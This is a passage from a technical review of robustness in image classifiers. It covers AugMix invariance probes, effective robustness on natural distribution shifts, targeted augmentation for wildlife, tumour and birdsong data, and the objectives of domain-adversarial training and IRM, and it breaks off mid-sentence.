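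Chance differences between samples can also raise the ratio. On ImageNet, 20,000 images is only 20 per class, and each class has 2,048 weights to fit. Two classifiers fitted to different samples of clean images might also differ noticeably, but Piratla and Shankar do not report that comparison.

When they removed the specific part of the final classifier and kept only the common part, the mean corruption error got worse. They mention this in a footnote, without giving numbers, and suggest applying the split during training instead. The result is evidence against the idea that the specific part is only overfitting, and it is what one would expect if that part contains features that help in both groups. They also remark that, between architectures on the same dataset, the ratio and the corruption error are inversely related. Taken literally, this means that the network with more specific features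 made fewer errors, which is the opposite of what would support their argument. However, they don't report the errors, and a comparison of two architectures is weak evidence.

### Accuracy on unblended and stronger distortions

The third test measures accuracy rather than features. AugMix blends distorted copies of an image with the original, and these networks had trained with a distortion severity of 3 on a scale from 0 to 10. Piratla and Shankar tested them on the same kinds of distortion at severities 3 and 5, with and without blending.

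| Test images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.6% | 71.2% |
| Blended, severity 3 | 91.8% | 69.9% |
| Unblended, severity 3 | 88.9% | 65.4% |
| Blended, severity 5 | 90.1% | 66.8% |
| Unblended, severity 5 | 87.0% | 61.4% |

On CIFAR-100, blended images at the training severity lowered the network's accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points, but unblended ones lowered it by 5.8 points, and unblended ones at a higher severity by 9.8. Piratla and Shankar, who call the robustness fragile, had expected good accuracy over the whole range between the original and the fully distorted image, since AugMix draws its blends from that range.

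Even ideal features would lose some accuracy, because distortion destroys information. A 32-by-32-pixel picture that AugMix has rotated, shifted and reduced to a few colours may no longer show which of 100 classes it belongs to. To separate this effect from a weakness in the network, one would need to measure the accuracy of people on the same images, or of a network trained on unblended images at severity 5. The test does show that AugMix networks are sensitive to how the training distortions are combined.

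### Do the tests support specialized features?

The near-chance result for the final representation does not prove invariance, but it fits invariance better than specialization. The final layer takes only this representation as input. If that representation had separate blocks of features for clean and augmented images, a linear discriminator could easily separate the two groups.

The discriminator's high accuracy one layer earlier is also compatible with an invariant final representation. A discriminator can detect a distortion from an image's pixels, so every network that ends with an invariant representation must have earlier layers that still contain detectable information about the distortion. The test shows where most of this information disappears. A ResNet produces its final representation by averaging each feature over all positions in the image. If Piratla and Shankar took their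 earlier layer from before this averaging, their discriminator had many more input values at that layer, which makes the domains easier to separate.

A probe is a classifier trained on a network's internal representations. High probe accuracy shows that a layer contains the information being probed for, but it is not evidence that the network uses that information in its own decisions. *Amnesic Probing* (2020), a study of language models, makes this objection to probing in general.

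*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives an example from vision. It tests two ImageNet networks that classify mainly by texture, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. A linear probe on AlexNet's convolutional layers identified the shape 77.9% of the time and the texture 65.6%. In ResNet-50, a probe before the final averaging identified the shape 66.2% of the time and the texture 80.9%. Both networks had computed a good deal of information about shape that had little influence on their answers. In ResNet-50, shape became harder to decode after the averaging, much as the distortion did in the AugMix networks.

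These three tests measured only networks trained with AugMix, so they can't show whether AugMix made the features more invariant, less invariant or neither. That would require the same measurements on ordinary networks.

### Comparisons with ordinary networks

Other studies do include such a comparison, mostly with simpler augmentations. *A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation* (2018) measures how much each layer's features change when images are transformed. It divides the change in a network trained with that transformation by the change in one trained without augmentation. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, averaged over ten training runs, the augmented network was more invariant in all but the first one or two layers, so augmentation does more than adjust the final classifier. The gain was steepest in the first block of layers and in the final averaging step.

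*SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) also compared networks trained with and without augmentation, and separated two properties that a discriminator does not distinguish. Its equivariance score measures whether a linear map connects the features of an image with those of its transformed copy. If one does, the information has survived, though possibly in another form. Its invariance score measures whether the information has stayed in the same form. Both scores range from 0 to 1. Lin et al. trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and tested it with small rotations, shifts and changes of size.

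| Deepest layer of ResNet-18 | Without augmentation | With augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance score | about 0.28 | about 0.41 |
| Equivariance score | about 0.45 | about 0.62 |

Augmentation raised both scores, so a layer can become more invariant while preserving more geometric information. Finding that information with a probe is therefore weaker evidence that the network has not learned invariance. Even with augmentation, though, the invariance score was 0.41, far from 1, and Lin and colleagues tested only the kinds of transformation the network had trained on.

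A less favourable result comes from Hernández-García, König and Kietzmann (2019), in *Learning robust visual representations using data augmentation invariance*. They compared the change in a layer's features under augmentation with the typical difference between two unrelated images:

$$\sigma^{(l)}=1-\frac{d^{(l)}(x,G(x))}{\frac1N\sum_j d^{(l)}(x,x_j)},$$

where G(x) is the transformed image and d is the mean squared difference between two sets of features in layer l. A score of 1 means that the features did not change, and 0 means that they changed as much as if someone had swapped the picture for another. In an all-convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with geometric, contrast and brightness changes, no layer was more invariant than the raw pixels. This doesn't contradict the gain over an ordinary network in the 2018 study, because an ordinary network's features could be less stable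 than the pixels.

Hernández-García and colleagues then added a loss that directly penalizes differences between the features of altered copies of the same image. Invariance now increased with depth in every layer except the top one, while test accuracy rose from 91.5% to 92.2%. Networks with very different amounts of internal invariance can therefore be about equally accurate.

*Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) reports that even untrained networks with different random weights share a very similar layer-by-layer pattern of invariance. Part of a trained network's pattern may therefore come from its architecture alone, which is another reason depth profiles are hard to interpret without a control network.

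Invariance to the training distortions does not imply invariance to others. In CIFAR-10 experiments, *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) finds that training on shifted images makes a network more invariant mainly to images shifted by the same procedure. Changing how the empty border was filled removed much of the benefit. Piratla and Shankar ran their discriminator only on AugMix's own distortions, so its near-chance accuracy does not show how the final representation responds to other distortions.

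### Do robust features become scarcer with depth?

In 2026, Yang and colleagues reported that features robust to corruption become rarer in deeper layers. This seems to conflict with the 2020 result, where the deepest layer was the most invariant. Their definition is narrower than the word "robust" suggests. They call feature k of layer l γ-robust to a corruption h if

$$\frac{\lVert z_{l,k}-\hat z_{l,k}\rVert}{\lVert x-h(x)\rVert}<\gamma,$$

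where z is the feature's value for the clean image x and ẑ its value for the corrupted image h(x). If a corruption changes the image by 10 units and the feature by 2, the ratio is 0.2, and the feature is robust for γ = 0.3 but not for γ = 0.1. The definition ignores the label, so a constant feature would count as perfectly robust. Comparisons between layers also depend on how the norm is scaled, since doubling all of a layer's outputs would otherwise double the ratio.

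Yang and colleagues measured the share of γ-robust features in a pretrained ResNet-18. Under both noise and fog, this share fell from the first stage to the fifth and again from the fifth to the ninth. The pattern was similar for the other corruptions in ImageNet-C.

The two findings are compatible. The ResNet-18 analysis does not compare networks trained with and without augmentation, and it uses corruptions such as noise and fog, while the 2020 networks were tested on the distortions they had trained on. The measurements also differ, since one tracks single features and the other tests whether the domain can be predicted from all of a layer's features together. Suppose a distortion shifts each feature by a tenth of its standard deviation. The best discriminator is right 52% of the time using one normally distributed feature, but 94% of the time using a thousand independent ones. The distortion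 can therefore be detectable from an early layer even if every feature in that layer is robust. Conversely, a distortion can move each image's features a long way without changing their overall distribution, for example if foggy beagles end up with the features that clear poodles had.

Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, likewise found that late layers are sensitive to unfamiliar changes. They froze publicly available networks and trained new linear classifiers on different layers, using only clean images. On CIFAR-10-C, the best earlier layer beat the final representation by 2 to 5 percentage points. On CIFAR-100-C, the gain was 3 points for a ResNet-18 and 1 for a vision transformer. They used corrupted images to choose the best layer, so a developer who knows nothing about the new domain could not obtain these gains. When they trained the new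 classifiers on corrupted images instead, the earlier layers of a ResNet still did better, by 6.3 points on CIFAR-10-C and 1.6 on CIFAR-100-C, which shows that the last layers had discarded or obscured useful information.

*Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. The final layers do worse relative to the middle ones as the new data get further from the pretraining data. A related study, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026), reports that accuracy instead rises steadily towards the last layers once the whole network has trained further on the new data. These new datasets have their own classes, so the shift is larger than a change of domain in the sense used here.

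The results suggest that the last layers learn to suppress the variation in the training images but remain sensitive to variation that was absent from them. That would explain why AugMix's distortions have so little effect on the last layers of a network trained with AugMix. This is still a conjecture, because none of these studies ran the same measurement on familiar and unfamiliar distortions in one augmentation-trained network.

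Yang and colleagues come closest to such a test. They measured the similarity between clean and corrupted representations at each depth of a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, before and after applying their method of replacing unstable channels. The method increased similarity at every depth. It also improved the network's mCE on three corruption benchmarks, including ImageNet-C, but slightly worsened it on ImageNet-C-bar, whose corruptions differ from those in ImageNet-C. So features that are more stable under some corruptions do not necessarily help against others.

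### How to tell whether a network uses a feature

An experimenter has to remove information from a network and see whether the predictions change to find out whether the network uses it. Yang and colleagues did a version of this with ResNet-18. They ranked the channels in its first stage by their stability under a corruption, kept either the stable or the unstable half, set the rest to zero, and fitted a new final classifier on clean images. For all 15 corruptions, accuracy fell less between clean and corrupted images when they kept the stable half. The stable channels thus affect what later layers can do. But because the classifier was new, the experiment does not measure how much the original network relied on those channels. Accuracy can also fall less because it was already low on clean images.

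Amnesic probing is more precise. The experimenter removes only the information in question from a layer, passes the edited features through the rest of the unchanged network, and compares the predictions. For clean and distorted images, the simplest way to do this is to find the direction v, of length 1, that leads from the average clean features to the average distorted features, and remove each image's component along it:

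$$z'=z-(v\cdot z)\,v .$$

The two averages are then equal. If the classifier is as accurate as before, the information in that direction was present but not needed. If accuracy drops, the network may have used that information, or the edit may have damaged something else. The standard control is to remove a random direction of the same size. In two of the three language experiments in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), random removal harmed the main task more than an older method of targeted removal did. The two newer methods named in the title, including the projection above, did not have this problem.

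Running this experiment on an AugMix network and an ordinary one, at the layer where Piratla and Shankar found high discriminator accuracy, would test their conclusion directly. If the network has specialized features for augmented images, the removal should reduce accuracy on those images more than random removal does. Even then, the network's use of this information would not mean that it had failed to become invariant. It could detect low contrast in an early layer and use that information to correct for it, making the final representation invariant.

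When accuracy falls under an unfamiliar distortion, comparing two linear probes can show whether the features have lost the class information or only moved it. One probe is fitted on clean images and the other on distorted images, and both are tested on distorted images. *Trainable sparse dendritic networks reveal regime-dependent roles for shunting inhibition and morphology* (2026) reports both results for a variant of AlexNet with tree-shaped units modelled on nerve cells. Probe accuracy was 34.9% on clean images. Under pixel noise, it was 24.7% with the refitted probe and 17.0% with the clean one. Of the 17.9-point drop, 10.2 points remained after refitting, and the other 7.7 arose because the noise had moved the features relative to a fixed classifier. More invariant features could recover those 7.7 points without any new information about the image.

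## Do the gains from augmentation carry over to real changes of place, camera and style?

Software produces every distortion in ImageNet-C, but developers usually worry more about changes that nobody programmed, such as a new camera, another country, or drawings in place of photographs. In 2020, two groups tested whether augmentation helps with such changes and reached conflicting conclusions. Taori, Dave and colleagues found in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* that robustness to synthetic distortions often gives little or no robustness to natural shifts, meaning test sets of unmodified images from new sources. *The Many Faces of Robustness* reports that some augmentations clearly help with some natural shifts. Both groups tested networks that are now old, but their way of measuring robustness still matters for newer ones.

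### Effective and relative robustness

A network that classifies ordinary test images better usually classifies images from elsewhere better too. A gain on a new test set may therefore come from a generally better classifier. To separate the two effects, Taori and colleagues plotted the accuracy of 78 standard ImageNet networks on ordinary images against their accuracy on a shifted test set. The points lie close to a straight line once both accuracies p are converted to log(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. If β(x) is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a network with ordinary accuracy x, the effective robustness of a network f is

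$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\bigl(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\bigr).$$

Relative robustness is simpler. It is the change in shifted accuracy when a developer applies a method to a given network. An invented example shows why both are needed:

| Network | Ordinary images | Shifted images | Line predicts | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
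| Plain | 76% | 65% | 65% | 0 | – |
| With method A | 79% | 70% | 68% | +2 | +5 |
| With method B | 70% | 61% | 57% | +4 | −4 |

Method A gains five points on the shifted images, but any network with 79% ordinary accuracy would gain three of those. Method B has higher effective robustness but makes the classifier less accurate on both test sets. A useful method needs to both improve accuracy on the shifted images and have positive effective robustness.

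Some real methods behave like Method B. Taori and colleagues tested networks on short runs of video frames that look alike to a person, and counted only the worst frame in each run. On one of the two video collections, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50s among them had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points. Effective robustness later became a common measure, and *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) used it to evaluate CLIP, a model trained on images with text.

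### A test of 204 networks

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 networks under 213 test conditions, including corruptions, adversarial changes and seven natural shifts. ImageNetV2 fits the line best of the natural shifts. Recht and colleagues created it by collecting new photographs, repeating the procedure behind the original ImageNet test set. People are about equally accurate on the two sets, but networks typically lose 11 to 14 percentage points. Part of this loss may come from statistical bias in how the new set was built. *The Many Faces of Robustness* cites an estimate by Engstrom and colleagues that correcting for this bias reduces the loss to 3.6 points.

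The table shows four ResNet-50s from this evaluation.

| Training | Ordinary images | Average over corruptions | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1% | 41.6% | −0.8 |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 50.8% | −0.5 |
| DeepAugment | 76.7% | 53.9% | +0.7 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 75.8% | 58.3% | −0.1 |

Together, the two augmentations raised accuracy on corruptions by almost 17 points, but the network's accuracy on ImageNetV2 was still about what its standard ImageNet accuracy would predict. Among nonstandard networks, the correlation between effective robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 0.24. Methods for improving robustness generally failed to help with real changes. The main exception was training on much larger and more varied datasets, which helped in several cases but not all.

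The correlation differs widely between natural shifts. It was 0.06 on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in varied scenes, and 0.02 on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. But on single frames from the two video collections it was 0.6 and 0.5, too high to call weak. Video frames often have motion blur and compression, so they may resemble the listed corruptions more closely. Both video sets are small, at 1,109 and 2,530 images.

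A correlation between two kinds of robustness is also a poor guide to what to train on. Effective robustness to brightness changes had a correlation of up to 0.56 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, the highest for any single corruption. Yet a ResNet-50 trained on brightness changes had an effective robustness of −0.3 on ImageNetV2. Networks that withstand brightness changes for other reasons may do well on new photographs, but training on brightness changes did not produce that benefit.

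### Renditions, real blur, storefronts and clothes

*The Many Faces of Robustness* introduced four new test collections, partly in reply to an early version of Taori and colleagues' paper. The best known, ImageNet-R, has 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, embroidery, origami, toys and tattoos. The researchers searched mainly on Flickr for phrases such as "lighthouse cartoon", paid annotators to select the correct images, and had graduate students check the result. ImageNet's annotators had instructions to exclude paintings and drawings, so a network trained only on ImageNet has seen few of them.

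Real Blurry Images contains 1,000 photographs that the researchers found on Flickr by searching for a class name plus the word "blurry". StreetView StoreFronts contains pictures of shops and other businesses in 20 classes. Its training pictures were taken in the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2019 with a new type of camera. Each shifted test set changes only the year, the camera or the country, so researchers can see which change lowers accuracy.

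The table gives error rates for a ResNet-50. For the storefronts, the researchers did not test the two augmentations together.

| Test images | Plain | AugMix | DeepAugment | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renditions (ImageNet-R) | 63.9% | 58.9% | 57.8% | 53.2% |
| Real blurry photographs | 58.7% | 54.4% | 54.2% | 51.7% |
| Storefronts, training conditions | 27.2% | 26.6% | 30.5% | – |
| Storefronts, older camera | 28.6% | 28.0% | 31.2% | – |
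| Storefronts, 2017 | 27.7% | 26.5% | 30.2% | – |
| Storefronts, France | 56.7% | 55.4% | 59.1% | – |

Augmentation improved accuracy on renditions and on images with real blur. On French storefronts the error doubled, and no method changed that by much. The older camera and the earlier year barely affected the network trained without augmentation, so augmentation had little to improve.

The fourth collection, DeepFashion Remixed, varies the size, visibility, viewpoint and zoom of clothes in photographs. The plain network's mean average precision (higher is better) fell from 77.6 under training conditions to 55.1 on average under the shifts. AugMix raised the two scores to 80.4 and 57.3, so it improved the classifier slightly but did not narrow the gap.

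The gain is also smaller on real blur than on simulated blur. With both augmentations, the average error on the four blurs in ImageNet-C fell from 65% to 45%, while the error on real blurry photographs fell by only seven points. *The Many Faces of Robustness* stresses that methods rank similarly on both, which supports using simulated blur to compare methods, but not to predict the size of a gain on real blur. The two gains are not strictly comparable, because the real photographs cover only 100 classes and probably contain milder blur or other difficulties.

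### The same network supports both conclusions

Taori and colleagues later added ImageNet-R to their evaluation. The ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 10.2 on ImageNet-R, compared with −0.1 on ImageNetV2. The two groups therefore agree on how this network performs. They disagreed over how far its results generalize, and each had good evidence for the shifts it had tested.

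In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, AugMix lowered a ResNet-50's error on renditions from 63.9% to 58.9%, and its error on ordinary photographs of the same classes from 7.9% to 7.1%. A plain ResNet-101, a deeper network, also has a 7.1% error on ordinary photographs, and its error on renditions is 60.7%. As a rough estimate, a generally better network would therefore gain about three of the five points on renditions, and about two come from something specific to AugMix. With both augmentations, the ResNet-50's error on ordinary photographs was 8.0%, no better than without them, so general improvement cannot explain the 10.7-point drop in its error on renditions.

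Across all the non-standard networks, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.35 with effective robustness on ImageNet-R. Among those that used augmentation or any other method except adversarial training and extra data, the correlation was 0.76. A corruption benchmark was therefore a fairly good guide to how augmentations compare on renditions, though not on new photographs.

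In 2021, Mintun and colleagues proposed that perceptual similarity could reconcile the two papers, because an augmentation would help on a natural shift if the images it produces look like that shift. They did not test this on natural shifts, but it fits most of the results above. AugMix and DeepAugment alter texture and colour, and an embroidered dog differs from a photographed one in both. Neither augmentation produces images that resemble a French shopfront, and ImageNetV2 has no visible distortion to imitate.

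But these judgements of similarity come after the results, so they could be made to fit almost any outcome. A proper test would measure similarity first and use it to predict the gain. Mintun and colleagues' distance would have to be changed for this, because it needs matched pairs of images, and a cartoon of a lighthouse has no matching photograph. A researcher might instead compare the average features of photographs and cartoons within each class.

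### Rankings on corruptions and on changes of style in 2025

Yoo and Yoon tested the same five augmentations on corruptions and on changes of style. They used two standard domain generalization datasets: PACS, which contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes, and OfficeHome, which contains everyday objects in four styles. A network trains on some of the styles and is tested on one it has not seen.

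The table shows the change in points when each augmentation is used, compared with training without it. Positive numbers are improvements. RandAugment applies randomly chosen standard image operations, and StyleAug repaints images in random styles.

| Augmentation | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C | PACS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | +15.3 | 0.0 | +2.3 | +0.3 |
| RandAugment | +10.9 | +2.5 | +3.6 | −0.8 |
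| PixMix | +20.0 | +7.9 | −0.3 | −4.5 |
| DeepAugment | −1.4 | +12.7 | −15.4 | −23.5 |
| StyleAug | 0.0 | −6.2 | +3.9 | −3.7 |

The methods rank differently on ImageNet-C than on the style collections. DeepAugment is best on ImageNet-C and worst on both style collections, while StyleAug is worst on ImageNet-C and best on PACS. The rank correlation between ImageNet-C and PACS is −0.9, and between ImageNet-C and OfficeHome −0.7. With only five methods, however, a correlation of at least 0.9 in either direction would occur by chance about one time in twelve. The methods also rank differently on the two corruption benchmarks, with a rank correlation of −0.1.

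Differences in set-up probably explain some of the disagreement. Yoo and Yoon used a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 on ImageNet and a ResNet-50 on the style collections. They also tuned the strength of StyleAug for the style collections. The drops in accuracy with DeepAugment are so large that they may result from how Yoo and Yoon applied it. In their experiments it reduced accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images by nine points, whereas in *The Many Faces of Robustness* it slightly improved accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

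Yoo and Yoon read the results as support for their theory that augmentations help by producing some images very close to the original. The results on the style collections fit this theory poorly. StyleAug produces almost no such images and gained the most on PACS, while PixMix does produce them and lost accuracy on both collections. Perceptual similarity explains the results somewhat better, since repainting resembles the move to paintings and cartoons in PACS. But it doesn't explain why StyleAug lost accuracy on OfficeHome, which also includes artistic images.

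A network in these tests also trains on several styles. On PACS, it may train on paintings and cartoons before being tested on sketches, so an augmentation that imitates a change of style has less to add than it would for a network trained only on photographs. These results therefore do not contradict the gains on ImageNet-R, but they show that a network can score well on corruptions and still lose accuracy on new styles.

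### Splitting an image into four kinds of features

So far the question has been whether an augmentation removes enough of the variation between domains. It can also remove too much. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, study photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, where the task is to name the animal. Each camera is a domain, since it stands in one place and takes all its pictures against nearly the same background. They split the content of an image into four parts:

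| Kind of feature | Differs between domains | Predicts the label across domains | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | no | yes | the animal |
| Noise | no | no | which way the animal faces |
| Useful and domain-dependent | yes | yes | savanna or rainforest |
| Spurious and domain-dependent | yes | no | two trees in view or three |

Gao and colleagues call the useful features "robust". Habitat is one of them, because elephants live in Kenyan savannas but not in Guatemalan forests. It helps most when the animal is blurred or half hidden and its shape alone is not enough to identify the species.

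A spurious feature is unrelated to the label across all possible cameras, but it may be correlated with the label across the few cameras in the training set. For example, if the only camera with three trees in view happens to stand where elephants pass, a network can learn to treat three trees as a sign of an elephant. Correcting this mistake requires pictures from more cameras, not just more pictures from the same ones.

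Gao and colleagues distinguish augmentations by what they randomize. A generic augmentation, such as flipping the picture, changes only noise. A domain-invariant augmentation randomizes everything that differs between domains, including the habitat. A targeted augmentation randomizes the spurious features and keeps the useful ones.

### The cost of randomizing everything

Gao and colleagues compare these options mathematically using a simplified model in which the label is a number. Each domain has hidden attributes, such as its habitat, with variance τ² across domains. The image shows these attributes with added noise of variance σ², so the ratio γ² = τ²/σ² measures how clearly they show. The label depends on the object and on the useful attributes, weighted by β.

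A model that ignores the useful attributes has an extra squared error of τ²‖β‖², because it misses their whole effect on the label. The best possible model reads them from noisy features, and so still has an error of τ²‖β‖² / (1 + γ²) from this source. The difference is the price of ignoring them:

$$K=\tau^2\lVert\beta\rVert^2-\frac{\tau^2\lVert\beta\rVert^2}{1+\gamma^2}=\frac{\tau^2\gamma^2\lVert\beta\rVert^2}{1+\gamma^2}.$$

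Gao and colleagues prove three results about the average error beyond that of the best possible model in new domains, given unlimited images from each of D training domains:

- With domain-invariant augmentation, it is exactly K, however many domains there are.
- Without augmentation or with a generic one, it is at least K(1 − D/p), where p is the number of domain-dependent features and D is smaller than p.
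- With targeted augmentation, it shrinks roughly in proportion to (log D)/D once D is large enough compared with the number of useful features.

Suppose there are 5 useful and 500 spurious features, γ² is 10, and the developer has images from 200 domains. The excess error is then K with domain-invariant augmentation, at least 0.60K without augmentation, and at most about 0.06K with targeted augmentation. Targeted augmentation has the lowest error because the model has to learn the effect of only 5 domain-dependent features from the 200 domains, instead of 505.

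The middle result is only a lower bound, so it does not prove that ordinary training beats domain-invariant augmentation. In a simulation with 5,000 images in total, domain-invariant augmentation did better than ordinary training with few domains and worse with many. With little data, relying on spurious features can do more harm than losing useful ones.

### Wildlife cameras, tumour slides and birdsong

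Gao and colleagues then built targeted augmentations for three real tasks. For the wildlife photographs, which came from 243 training cameras, they cut out the animal and pasted it onto a background from another camera that had also recorded that species. This changes the trees but roughly preserves the habitat. For microscope slides of lymph nodes, where the task is to detect tumours and each hospital is a domain, they varied the colour of the tissue stain. Hospitals differ in how they stain tissue and also in the stages of cancer they treat, but signs of the stage help to identify a tumour.

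In the third task, the network has to identify a bird from an audio recording, and each microphone is a domain. Gao and colleagues pasted bird calls onto other recordings from the same region, so that clues such as the sound of local insects remained. The network receives each recording as an image of its frequencies over time, but the result applies to photographs only by analogy.

The table gives scores in new domains. Macro F1 combines false alarms and missed cases into one score for each species, then averages those scores, so rare species count as much as common ones.

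| Training | Wildlife, macro F1 | Tumours, accuracy | Birdsong (audio), macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 30.2 | 65.2% | 27.8 |
| Best generic augmentation | 33.3 | 75.3% | 31.8 |
| Training against a domain discriminator | 28.6 | 64.5% | 27.0 |
| Pasting onto any background | 34.7 | – | 33.7 |
| Targeted augmentation | 36.5 | 90.5% | 37.8 |

Targeted augmentation performed best on all three tasks. On the wildlife photographs it also had positive effective robustness, whereas generic augmentations moved networks along the existing line. Methods that train directly for invariance also lay above the line on those photographs, but most of them scored lower than ordinary training in new domains, as method B did in the invented example.

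Pasting onto any background tests the central claim, because it randomizes the habitat as well. It scored 1.8 points lower than the targeted version on wildlife and 4.1 points lower on birdsong, so preserving the habitat helps. But it still produced 4.5 of the 6.3 points gained on wildlife, so most of that benefit came from breaking the link between animals and particular backgrounds, which an advocate of invariance would also recommend. The tumour gain is the largest of the three, and it shows how much stain colour misleads a network. It has no such comparison, though, so we can't tell how much the network gained from keeping signs of the cancer's stage.

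Targeted augmentation helped less when Gao and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP. Compared with no augmentation, it raised the wildlife score from 43.5 to 45.5 and tumour accuracy from 96.0% to 97.1%.

### When the domain carries information about the label

Suppose a wildlife camera records a blurred grey animal whose outline fits an elephant and a tapir equally well. Among such pictures, 99% of those from savanna cameras show elephants, and 99% of those from forest cameras show tapirs. If the two habitats are equally common among these pictures, a classifier that uses the habitat is right 99% of the time, while one that is fully invariant to the camera's location is right 50% of the time.

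Whether "invariant" features can include the habitat depends on the definition of invariance. Marginal invariance excludes it, because features that encode habitat would have different distributions on a savanna camera and a forest camera. Class-conditional invariance also excludes it for any species that lives in both habitats. A leopard, for example, always has a savanna background on one camera and a forest background on the other. Predictor invariance allows features to include the habitat if a given combination of animal shape and habitat indicates the same species with the same probability everywhere. This can hold only approximately, because real savannas differ in their mix of species, but predictor invariance is the only one of the three that does not require discarding useful information.

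The habitat is useful only in some domains. Gao and colleagues assume that new cameras come from the same population as the training cameras, and they measure average performance over that population. In a zoo that keeps elephants in a wooded enclosure, the classifier that relies on habitat would call nearly every blurred elephant a tapir, while the one that ignores habitat would still be right half the time. A developer who wants the best average over ordinary cameras therefore has a reason to use the habitat, but one who has to guard against the worst possible domain has a reason to ignore it. Either choice is consistent with the goal that Yin and colleagues stated.

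Targeted augmentation also depends on someone knowing which features are spurious. This requires knowing how domains differ, but not which domains the model will meet later, such as where the next camera will be placed. Gao and colleagues listed these differences by hand for each task, and they suggest that future methods might learn them from the training domains instead.

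## Does training for invariance directly produce classifiers that work in new domains?

Augmentation changes the training images, and the network learns features that help it classify them. Other methods build invariance into the training objective by penalizing features that differ between domains in a specified way. Two of the best known are domain-adversarial training, which aims at marginal invariance, and invariant risk minimization (IRM), which aims at a weak form of predictor invariance.

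Domain-adversarial training and IRM need different data. Domain-adversarial training comes from domain adaptation, where a developer has labelled images from one domain (the source) and unlabelled images from the domain where the classifier will be used (the target). IRM needs labelled images from several training domains but none from the target, so it suits domain generalization.

### Training features to defeat a domain discriminator

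Domain-adversarial training, which Ganin and colleagues published in 2015, trains three networks together: a feature network g, a classifier f, and a discriminator that guesses from g(x) whether the image x came from the source or the target. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, describe it as a zero-sum game between the discriminator and the feature network. Each training step adjusts all three networks:

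- the discriminator, to tell the two domains apart more often
- the classifier, to label more source images correctly
- the feature network, to help the classifier and to make the discriminator fail

To make the discriminator fail, training computes the change in g that would most help the discriminator, then changes g in the opposite direction. If this works, the discriminator's accuracy ends up near chance while the classifier stays accurate on the source domain.

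Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, write the objective that many such methods share as

$$\min_{g,f}\ \underbrace{\hat R_S(f\circ g)}_{\text{source loss}}+\alpha\,\underbrace{d\bigl(\hat P_S(Z),\hat P_T(Z)\bigr)}_{\text{distance between domains}},$$

where α sets the price of a difference between the domains. Suppose α is 0.5. A representation with a source loss of 0.05 and a distance of 0.6 scores 0.35. One with a loss of 0.08 and a distance of 0.1 scores 0.13, so training prefers it although it classifies the source slightly worse. No target label appears anywhere in the formula.

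### One classifier that is optimal in every training domain

IRM looks for a representation on which the same final classifier is the best possible in every training domain. At the best possible weights, no small change reduces the loss, so the gradient is zero. A program can therefore penalize the size of the gradient in each domain. Salaudeen and Koyejo use a version of this penalty, which gives the objective

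$$\min_{g,w}\ \frac1E\sum_{e=1}^{E}\Bigl[R_e(w\circ g)+\lambda\,\bigl\lVert\nabla_w R_e(w\circ g)\bigr\rVert_2\Bigr],$$

where R_e is the loss in training domain e, E is the number of domains and w stands for the weights of the final classifier.

For example, say the label is +1 for "dog" and −1 for "cat", and the representation can hold only one feature z, which is also +1 or −1. Shape matches the label for 75% of the images in both training domains. Colour matches it for 90% in one domain and 80% in the other. If the classifier outputs wz and the loss is the squared error, a feature that matches the label with probability p has an expected loss of 1 − 2w(2p − 1) + w², which is lowest at w = 2p − 1.

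| Feature | Best weight, domain 1 | Best weight, domain 2 | Average loss with one shared weight | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Colour | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.2 |

Ordinary training produces a classifier that uses colour, because its loss is 0.51, compared with 0.75 for one that uses shape. IRM adds a penalty of 0.2λ to the colour classifier's loss, so it produces the shape classifier once λ exceeds 1.2. In a new domain where colour is right for only 10% of the images, the shape classifier is still 75% accurate, while the colour classifier is 10% accurate.

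IRM can fail when there are several misleading cues. Suppose background predicts the label correctly for 90% of the images in domain 1 and 80% in domain 2, lighting does so for 80% and 90%, and the two cues are independent within each class. The sum of the two cues then has the same relation to the label in both domains. A classifier that uses this sum has zero penalty and a loss of 0.34, so IRM selects it over one that uses shape at any value of λ, even though both cues can reverse in a third domain. Salaudeen and Koyejo cite a result that IRM can retain spurious features unless the training domains outnumber them. Photographs probably contain many such features, while the standard test collections have only three to six domains.

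### The bound on target error

The usual justification for domain-adversarial training is a theorem by Ben-David and colleagues. Let h be a classifier from a permitted set H, and let ε_S and ε_T be error rates on the source and the target. Leaving out a term that shrinks as the number of images grows,

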